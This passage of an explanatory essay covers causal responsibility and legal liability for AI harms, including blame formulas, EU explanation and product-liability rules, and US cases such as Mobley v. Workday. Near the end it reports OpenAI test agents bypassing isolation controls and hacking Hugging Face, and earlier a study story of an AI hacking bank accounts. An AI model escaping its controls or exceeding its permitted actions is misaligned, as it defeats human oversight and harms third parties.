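A court dividing compensation needs shares that add up to the whole, so the Shapley value suits it better. Some laws require such a division. In certain discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. But relative fault also depends on things neither number measures, such as what each party knew and why it acted. If the vendor knew about the penalty for career breaks and hid it, while the employer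 had a good reason to raise the mark, few people would think an equal split fair.

### What each party knew

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as its degree of responsibility averaged over the situations it considered possible before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

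In the hiring case with the small changes, suppose the vendor's tests had shown that fine-tuning lowers the scores of applicants like this one by 0.05, and the vendor saw a one-in-five chance that a customer would raise the mark to 0.60. At that mark the rejection depends on the fine-tuning, and at the old mark there is no rejection. The vendor's degree of blame is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.2.

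The employer's degree of blame depends on what the vendor told it. If the employer had no reason to think that fine-tuning had lowered anyone's score, it would have expected her to pass with a score of 0.62, so its degree of blame is 0. If the vendor had warned it about the 0.05, the employer could have foreseen the rejection, and its degree of blame is 1.

Ignorance can also increase blame. With the large changes, an employer that believed the scores were unaffected would still have expected an applicant with 0.62 to fail at 0.65, and would have thought its decision was the only reason. The employer's degree of blame is therefore 1, although its degree of responsibility is 1/2.

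A vendor that never tested for career breaks might honestly believe there was no penalty for them, which would reduce its degree of blame to 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. He is not to blame for the patient's death if he is judged by what he believed. A lawyer could argue that he should have read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high if he is judged by what he would then have known. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so somebody has to decide which set to use.

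Beckers makes knowledge a condition of being responsible at all. He requires that the agent had control over the action, that the action caused the outcome, and that the agent believed a different action would have avoided responsibility. This account helps with the large changes, where neither company alone could have prevented the rejection but each could have avoided being a cause of it. Two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment are both responsible for the same reason.

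Read literally, the condition about belief would excuse a vendor that deliberately avoided finding out about a risk. Beckers also puts the condition more loosely, requiring that the agent should have been able to foresee the risk. That version suits companies better, because they can usually test before they sell. The vendor could have discovered the risk just by scoring some CVs twice.

### An early application to human and AI decisions

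Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, applied causal models to decisions that people and AI systems make together. They call an action blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely than some alternative would have:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(φ = 1 | a) − P(φ = 1 | a′)}

Here φ is 1 if the bad outcome happens, a is the action and a′ is the alternative. In their main example, a is using an AI system that asks a human for help when it is unsure, and a′ is leaving every decision to the human. They then reduce the result if the action saves money or time.

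One way to assign responsibility for an individual error is to consider whether the human working alone would have made the same mistake. If not, the error is avoidable, and the AI and the designer of the mechanism for requesting help are responsible. If the human would have made it too, the error is inevitable. The human is then responsible if the AI asked for help, and the AI and the designer are responsible if it did not.

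They tested the method on a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays, which a diagnostic system classified as pneumonia or normal. A simple neural network processed each image first and passed it to the second reader if the network's confidence fell between two thresholds. This arrangement had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, of 0.831, compared with 0.896 when the second reader classified every image. There were 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. The network had passed on the images for only two of the inevitable errors and had classified the other 83 itself.

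Qi and colleagues, however, used ResNet-18, a stronger neural network, as the second reader in place of a doctor, so the test shows how to do the calculation but not how doctors and AI systems share mistakes. A real doctor who sees the AI's suggestion may be swayed by it, as many of the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were, but ResNet-18 would not be. The test also measured the fall in F1 rather than the difference in probability that the formula requires.

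Responsibility for the 83 unflagged errors is harder to justify on causal grounds. Asking for help would have changed nothing, because the second reader would have made the same mistake. Qi and colleagues accept this but still hold the AI and the designer responsible, because they think a trustworthy system should always consider asking. That rule may be sensible, but it is a standard of conduct they added to the causal model.

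The other example from Qi and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the alternative used for comparison. GPT-4 replaced one of two human essay graders, and agreement with the reference scores was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They subtract this from 1 to get a degree of blameworthiness of 0.522. But the reference scores came from human graders, so the method counted every difference from them as an error by GPT-4.

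### When the answer is "the AI"

Under these rules, the AI is partly responsible for 156 of the 158 errors in the X-ray test. An AI system cannot answer to a forum or pay compensation, so whoever applies the method has to replace "the AI" with the company that trained the network and the hospital that chose to rely on it. The designer of the help mechanism and whoever set the two thresholds are already people or companies.

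An AI system's share of the blame does not automatically pass to the people who developed or deployed it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. At first, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's blame moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. If an expert told a court that the hiring filter was 40 per cent responsible, part of that share could end up with the applicant.

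Ordinary judgements differ from the formulas in other ways. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) gave participants a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI then decides to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's causal role at 80.4 out of 100 and the user's at 42.2. When a later version of the story added a developer that had skipped its security tests, ratings of the user fell but ratings of the AI barely changed. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could assign responsibility to the developer without lowering the user's rating. In Chockler and Halpern's calculation, adding another party whose mistake was also necessary would leave the user's degree of responsibility at 1.

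### Applications since 2025

More recent work applies these ideas to teams of AI agents. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) treats an agent's run as a structural causal model and reruns it from a chosen step to see how often the failure recurs. When two steps cause a failure only in combination, undoing either one removes it, so each appears fully responsible. Shah calls this double-counting and instead divides responsibility using the Shapley value, which gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 in a test on an artificial model with known causes. Chockler and Halpern would consider it correct to give each step a degree of responsibility of 1. The disagreement is about whether the investigator wants to know who could have prevented the failure or how to divide responsibility for it.

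Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for chance when dividing responsibility. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and they crash unless at least one stops. Braking would stop the first car 80 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, but neither brakes. Even if both had braked, there would have been a 12 per cent chance of a crash, so they divide only the remaining 0.88 between the cars. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was better able to prevent the crash.

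It seems right to expect more of those who can do more, but the calculation takes each party's abilities as given. If the second car stops badly because its owner never replaced the tyres, the owner's neglect reduces that car's share of responsibility. A hiring vendor with no means of testing for career breaks could have its share reduced in the same way.

The most developed system is *AUDITA*, designed for fleets of robots and other groups of agents. It works from signed records of every command. It first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, as with Billy's rock, then calculates a degree of responsibility for each party and reruns the incident to confirm each cause. It reports four findings separately: whether a party had a duty, whether it breached the duty, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. If a robot operator broke a rule but the breach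 had no effect on the accident, *AUDITA* would therefore report the breach without treating it as a cause.

In tests on a team of language models solving maths problems, 95 to 98 per cent of the failures had at least two causes, a model that made a mistake and another that should have caught it. A method that names a single culprit would get nearly all of the failures wrong. *AUDITA*'s average error was 0.170, against 0.589 for a language model that read the log and picked a culprit, and 0.223 for the Shapley value. The comparison favours *AUDITA* because the correct answers were themselves degrees of responsibility, calculated by Chockler and Halpern's method with duties included.

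A test on accidents for which nobody was responsible is more persuasive. Language models named a culprit every time, even when the instructions allowed "none" as an answer, while *AUDITA* never did. *AUDITA*'s exact guarantees hold only for software that can be rerun identically. The paper presents the results as evidence for courts and insurers, who would still decide how to divide liability.

### Who chooses the model and the baseline

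In a claim over the large changes, the vendor and the employer could each reduce their degree of responsibility to 0 by drawing up a model that treats the other's decision as a fixed background condition. The vendor's model could fix the pass mark at 0.65. The applicant then fails with or without fine-tuning, so the vendor's degree drops from 1/2 to 0. The employer's model could fix the score at 0.53. The applicant then fails under both the old and new marks, so the employer's degree is also 0.

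The degrees also depend on how finely the causal model divides each party's actions. If the employer had raised the mark from 0.55 to 0.65 in ten monthly steps, and the model had a variable for each, three steps would have to be undone before the fine-tuning became decisive. The vendor's degree would be 1/4, and so would that of each of the employer's steps. The employer would have halved its own degree, from 1/2 to 1/4, by making the change in steps. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) proposes measures that prevent a party from reducing its degree in this way.

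They also show that, as with causal fairness, the data may not be enough to determine which model is right when decisions involve chance. The division of responsibility also depends on how a cause is defined. In their simulations of a card game, correcting what they saw as faults in existing definitions changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the measure.

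The baseline is what the analyst assumes a party would have done instead. The calculations so far assume that the vendor would not have fine-tuned the model. But a vendor that sells hiring filters would probably have fine-tuned it on better records. If the applicant would then have scored 0.59, she would still have failed at a mark of 0.60 and passed at 0.55, as she did with 0.57. With the small changes, assuming that the vendor would have used better records therefore lowers its degree from 1 to 0.

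### Blameless causes and omissions

A party can cause an outcome without doing anything wrong. The applicant would have passed if she had left the career break off her CV, so her honesty could count as a cause with degree 1. *AUDITA* describes how a malicious agent can exploit this by following a rule to do harm only if an innocent agent sends a routine message, which makes the innocent agent a cause of the harm. The system therefore holds a party culpable only if it both caused the harm and breached a duty of its own.

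Counting omissions adds even more causes. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, only one of whom is assigned to a sick patient. None of them treats the patient, who would have recovered if any of them had. Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and considers only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. It would be normal for the assigned doctor to treat the patient but abnormal for the other 99 to step in, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. Similarly, leaving a career break off a CV is less normal than including it, so the applicant's honesty no longer counts as a cause.

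"Normal" here covers both what usually happens and what people ought to do, so the causal calculation depends on norms. Halpern admits that a modeller could use the ranking to rule out almost any cause. He suggests taking the norms from sources such as legislation, contracts and the standard of a reasonable person. In the hiring case, a responsibility map agreed before release would show whose failure to act was abnormal.

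Counting omissions also assigns the recruiter a high degree of responsibility. If the model includes her decision not to overrule the filter, her degree is 1 in both versions of the case, because she could have prevented the rejection alone. With the large changes, the vendor and the employer still have only 1/2 each. The Shapley value increases her responsibility relative to theirs, giving her 2/3 and each company 1/6. These formulas reproduce what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, in which the last person in the chain takes the blame.

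The degree of blame corrects this if the court considers what the recruiter could have known. Suppose she approves a rejection after 40 seconds, knowing only that about 4 per cent of rejections are wrong. Based on what she knew, her degree of blame for rejecting a suitable applicant is about 0.04. If reading the file properly would have led her to think it 90 per cent likely that the applicant deserved an interview, her degree of blame based on what she could have known is 0.9.

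Standards of conduct can matter more than causes in deciding who is culpable. When *AUDITA*'s developers kept the causal facts of incidents the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always state the standard behind it. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out a person's intentions and other options, both of which are needed for moral judgement.

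### The defence of causal models

Defenders of causal models accept that the results depend on the model. Halpern considers this an advantage, because people who argue informally about causes also rely on assumptions about how the world works, usually without stating them. A formal model shifts the argument to which description of the world is more accurate.

This is a good defence in the hiring case. The vendor's degree of 0 depends on treating the pass mark as fixed, and a court that can see this assumption can ask why the vendor made it when its filter has an adjustable mark. The court can also ask why the employer's model treats the score as fixed. Without the equations, each company would say only that the applicant would have failed anyway, which is true but sounds like an excuse.

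The defence works only if the court or regulator can see the equations. It should ask for the variables, the baselines and the assumed duties before anyone calculates a degree of responsibility, and then have the same analyst run each side's model. If the vendor's degree of responsibility is 0 in its own model and 1/2 in one that includes both companies' decisions, the court can see that it has to rule on whether both decisions belong in the model.

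## Explanation, appeal and compensation for people harmed

A court can weigh competing causal models only after someone brings a claim, and a rejected job applicant usually has only a rejection letter to start from. She has to find out why the employer turned her down, ask it to reconsider and, if that fails, find a law that compensates the kind of loss she suffered. EU law helps her more with getting an explanation than with getting compensation.

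### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people demand an explanation from the deployer, which in the hiring case is the employer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the employer must explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that rely on the output of a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects. The applicant must believe that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, but she does not have to prove it first.

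The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those that manage critical infrastructure. It applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. Most medical devices are high-risk under a separate part of the Act and are not on that list, so a patient whose scan an AI device misread could not use Article 86. The article also does not require anyone to reconsider the decision.

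The starting date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 is also open to argument. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the 2026 amendments postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III for hiring systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the applicant appears to have the right already. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so an employer could argue that no hiring filter legally counts as high-risk yet.

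An applicant who wants an answer now should therefore also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data, including her score, normally within a month of her request. If the decision was automated, she can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. She sends the request to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A hiring vendor often processes applications on the employer's instructions, in which case the employer is the controller and has to get the facts from the vendor.

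Employers will often deny that the decision was automated, because Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing and their recruiter opens every file. But in the earlier *SCHUFA* case, the EU's top court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A recruiter who spends 40 seconds on each file and overrules one rejection in 200 seems to draw strongly on the filter, although her override rate alone does not prove it.

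### What the employer has to disclose

The leading ruling on explanations of automated decisions, case C-203/22, concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good, so it did not explain the refusal.

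An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought the agency should hand over its mathematical formula, the values it had assigned to her and a list of comparable scores. The Court of Justice required a simpler explanation, in which the controller describes the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A formula alone is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

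A company cannot withhold details simply by calling them a trade secret. It must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that generally deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

For the hiring filter, a good explanation would fit in a paragraph. The employer would tell the applicant that the filter read her experience, qualifications and employment dates, that it scored her 72 against a pass mark of 75, that the same application without her career break would have scored 78, and that a recruiter looked at the file for 38 seconds. This doesn't expose the vendor's code, but it does give her grounds for a discrimination claim, so an employer may prefer to talk only about her experience. The ruling does not specify which variation a company has to mention, so she should ask for every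 change that would have reversed the result on its own.

BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the article to have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it. That seems right for credit scores, where the GDPR already provides most of the protection. Article 86 could matter more in hiring because it covers any decision made "on the basis of" a system's output, so involving a recruiter does not exempt an employer.

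### Getting someone to look again

The GDPR generally prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. She has no right to a different result, and the GDPR does not describe the review in any detail.

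An employer that wants its review to catch mistakes could proceed as follows:

1. It suspends deletion of the applicant's records, including the vendor's part of them.
2. A second recruiter, who can overrule the first, reads the application and the applicant's comments without seeing the score.
3. If the second recruiter would have interviewed her, the employer offers an interview. If someone else has already taken the job, it offers one for the next comparable vacancy.
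4. The employer looks for other people with the same problem. Here it would ask the vendor to rescore every rejected application that contains a career break.

The last step matters because few people complain. The filter wrongly rejects 336 people each year. If one in 50 of them asked for a review, the employer would hear from about seven. Appeals cannot replace the quarterly samples, but a single appeal can reveal a fault that affects a hundred other people.

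### Fault and strict liability

A review may come too late, and it cannot undo an injury. The person harmed then needs compensation, and most legal systems offer two main routes. One is fault-based liability, which requires the claimant to prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused her loss. With AI this can be expensive, because the evidence is in the company's test results, training data and internal emails.

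Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In product liability, she must still show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A manufacturer can therefore be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but carelessness alone does not make it strictly liable.

The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985, but lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, settles the question by including software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

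### Whom an injured person can sue

The directive gives the injured person a series of possible defendants, so that somebody in the EU can nearly always be sued:

| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product was defective. A company that sells the product under its own name, or builds it for its own use, also counts as the manufacturer |
| Maker of a component, such as an AI model | The component made the product defective, and the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration |
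| Company that substantially modifies a product | It made the change outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplied the product or put it into service |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Company that stores and ships the product | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Distributor, and in some cases an online marketplace | Nobody can identify a liable party in the EU, and the distributor does not name one or its own supplier within a month of being asked |

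When several of these parties are liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others, and causal models might be useful for dividing responsibility among them. A manufacturer cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract, or reduce it because a third party also contributed to the damage. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

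A hospital that merely uses a defective system does not appear in the table. A patient who wants to sue the hospital for ignoring a warning would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

### Defects, defences and losses

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, its effect on connected products and any ability to keep learning after release. So Matthias's lift manufacturer could not treat the lift's later learning as irrelevant.

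A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within its control. This new exception suits AI products, since many companies can alter them remotely for years after release. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given scientific knowledge at the time. This "development risk" defence is harder to use than it sounds, because it depends on what anyone could have known, not on what that company tested.

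People can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. They cannot claim for property used only for professional purposes, or for data used for professional purposes. Compensation covers the resulting financial losses, and covers pain and distress only as far as national law allows. A person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

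### An insulin pump with a missing log

A claim for compensation can depend on a single record. Suppose a company puts an AI-controlled insulin pump on the market in 2027 that reads a glucose sensor and sets the patient's dose. One night a patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low, and he has a seizure and breaks his hip. In the morning, the pump's reservoir holds 21 units less than at bedtime, although he normally uses seven overnight. The manufacturer suggests that he ordered the extra 14 units himself. A log on its servers would show whether he or the software ordered them.

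Under Article 9 of the directive, the patient can ask the court to order disclosure once he has enough evidence to make his claim plausible. The empty reservoir and his hospital records would probably be enough. The result then depends on the log:

| What happens to the log | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer discloses it, and it shows that the software ordered the insulin | He has strong direct evidence of a defect |
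| The manufacturer discloses it, and it shows that he ordered the insulin | His claim probably fails, unless a safe pump would have questioned such a large dose |
| The manufacturer has it but withholds it | The court presumes that the pump was defective |
| The manufacturer never kept it | No presumption follows automatically |

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. Dangerously low blood sugar is typical of an insulin overdose, so the manufacturer would have to prove another cause. Defendants can rebut all the presumptions in Article 10 in this way.

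He is in a weaker position if there was never a log, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. Under Article 10, he could still show an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, but the manufacturer disputes that there was one. He could also show that the pump did not comply with a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of injury. A rule that requires logs might qualify, although a manufacturer would argue that logs are for investigating injuries, not preventing them. The AI Act's logging duty will not apply to AI in such products until August 2028.

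His best route is probably the presumption for technically complex cases. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and he shows that they are likely. The reservoir reading helps him here, and without it he might not even get a disclosure order.

Records from other patients could also help. In 2015 the Court of Justice allowed courts to treat a pacemaker as defective because its product group had an unusually high failure rate, even without proof that the individual device was faulty (Mondaq's *Defective by design*). If other pumps with the same software version had released too much insulin, the patient could make a similar argument.

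The rules give manufacturers an incentive not to keep logs, because a manufacturer that withholds a damaging log faces a presumption against it, while one that never kept a log may not. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating the absence of an ordinary safety record as a reason that proof is excessively difficult.

### When the new rules apply

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text referred to products released "after 9 December", while the old directive continued to cover those released before that date, so a product released on the day itself would have fallen under neither. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Pumps and software released earlier stay under the old rules, so courts will apply both directives for years.

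Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft replacement for the country's product liability act in September 2025. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and in some cases the person can sue the state for the delay.

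National laws will also differ after the deadline. Countries decide how far to compensate pain and distress, and some can exclude the development risk defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. The new directive lets countries keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026.

### Why the applicant needs discrimination law

None of this helps the rejected applicant, who lost a chance at a salary but has no injury, damaged property or destroyed data. The directive's preamble states that discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under it.

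She could instead argue that the filter discriminated indirectly against women, who take more career breaks than men. Under EU equality law, if she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none or that the practice was justified. As evidence, she might use the explanation she received, the score of 78 without the break, and figures on how many women and men the penalty affected.

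Getting those figures may be difficult. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else. But it added that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can be one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

Countries may not set a fixed upper limit on compensation for sex discrimination unless the employer proves that the applicant's only damage was its refusal to consider her application. In practice, a woman who would probably have got the job can claim much more than one who would have been interviewed but lost to a better candidate.

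Many other people harmed by the filter's mistakes have no discrimination claim. If it rejects a man because it misread the date of his degree, the error may not disadvantage any protected group. The GDPR allows compensation when an infringement causes actual damage, including distress, but a wrong score is not always an infringement. For most of the 336 people, an explanation and a proper review are the only realistic remedies.

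### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped people harmed by AI systems. It would have left fault-based liability to national law but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. In some cases, they would also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as one example of the harm it had in mind.

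In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Calls for new EU rules resumed in October 2026.

Supporters of further rules argue that the Product Liability Directive leaves out the harms that high-risk systems most often threaten, such as lost jobs, loans and benefits, and that a claimant's chances will depend on which of the 27 national legal systems she uses. Opponents reply that the directive's new rules have not yet been tested, that companies already face the AI Act and the GDPR, and that more rules would cost smaller firms money before anyone knows whether the existing ones leave a gap.

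Some critics of the withdrawal also disliked the proposal. In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini argued that a fault-based directive would have done little and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems instead. Claimants would then not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability works less well for hiring, because employers legitimately reject most applicants and someone still has to establish which rejections were wrongful. A narrower law would be enough for hiring. It could extend the court-ordered disclosure in Article 9 to discrimination and other claims about listed high-risk systems. That would address applicants' main difficulty, getting evidence, without rewriting 27 national systems of fault liability.

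### California's bar on blaming the AI

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so claimants rely on state law and older federal statutes. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This would apply to the model company, the vendor and the employer in the hiring case.

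In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for wrong advice its website chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable. A defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. Matthias's lift manufacturer could not argue that the lift had acted by itself, but it could still argue that the half-hour wait was unforeseeable. The law therefore closes the responsibility gap only where a defendant would have used the AI's autonomy as an excuse. If the behaviour really was unforeseeable, a claimant who has to prove negligence may still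 lose.

### Suing the vendor in *Mobley v. Workday*

American discrimination law applies mainly to employers, so a vendor can argue that it is the wrong defendant. A lawsuit in California is testing this argument. Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, discriminated against him and other applicants by race, age and disability.

In July 2024, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of Mobley's case against Workday continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Drawing on an older appeal court decision, the judge held that an agent can be liable in its own right if an employer has delegated traditional hiring functions to it (reasoning quoted in the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *California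 District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*). Mobley had alleged such delegation, claiming that Workday's tools rejected some applicants and recommended others.

The judge contrasted this with spreadsheets and email, which employers also use in hiring but without delegating responsibility to them (Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday*). She also worried that, without liability for agents, applicants might have nobody to sue for intentional discrimination if a vendor deliberately built a discriminatory filter and sold it to employers who didn't know it was discriminatory.

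The judge assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. She allowed his disparate impact claim to proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim against Workday, a step for which Mobley had to meet only a low bar (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

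More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The court has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027 and has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

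Many of Workday's arguments concern the difficulty of tracing a rejection through a supply chain. It argues that:

- two different companies built the three disputed features, using different training data, and each customer configures them;
- for most people in the age group, there is no evidence that the features ever scored them;
- the data available to the plaintiffs' expert did not contain applicants' ages;
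- applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weak as it stands. Most job applications fail, with or without AI, so the useful comparison is between rejection rates, not lists of people who failed. The argument about missing scores is stronger. If nobody can establish who was scored, the court may have to examine thousands of jobs separately, and few applicants could afford that. It would be perverse for poor records to protect a vendor this way, but American law has no equivalent of the EU's presumption for claimants who can show only that a defect is likely.

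The agency theory could let the applicant in the hiring case sue the vendor, which knew about the penalty for career breaks. Her claim against the employer does not reach the vendor. But the theory depends on facts that employers and vendors can arrange. For example, a vendor whose software only highlights parts of a CV has a better defence than one whose software sorts applicants into rejects and candidates.

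### California's suit against OpenAI

A system can also do harm before anyone has sold it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack.

The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about safety. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. No court has ruled on these allegations.

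OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

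The EU's product rules would be of little use here because Hugging Face is a company rather than a natural person, its data are professional, and OpenAI could argue that it had not yet put the test models on the market. California instead relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with a community's shared rights. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

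The penalties could be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it instead counted each misleading statement or each customer, the sum could be far larger. Either way, a court order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect its conduct more than the penalties would.

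In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over risks from ChatGPT and also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, in an attempt to hold him accountable. The state's claims include negligence and strict liability, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Whether liability changes conduct

Economists expect liability to improve conduct because a company that must pay for harm will spend money to prevent it. This works only if injured people notice the harm, sue and win. In the hiring case, the filter wrongly rejects about 134 applicants with career breaks each year at one employer. Suppose one in 100 of them wins €10,000. The employer would then expect to pay about €13,400 a year, too little to justify a €50,000 repair unless the employer looked several years ahead. If the vendor had 50 similar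 customers and was liable to all their applicants, it would expect to pay €670,000 a year and would fix the filter at once. This is a good practical reason to let applicants sue vendors, however courts interpret the word "agent".

There is hardly any direct evidence on how liability affects the use of AI, because courts have decided so few cases. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of medical malpractice in 2020, and most found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared American military patients who could sue their doctors with those who could not. Hospitals spent about 5 per cent less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to them. Some of the extra care that liability produces may therefore protect only the doctor. The nearest equivalent for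 AI would be a recruiter who adds a note to every file just to guard against a legal claim.

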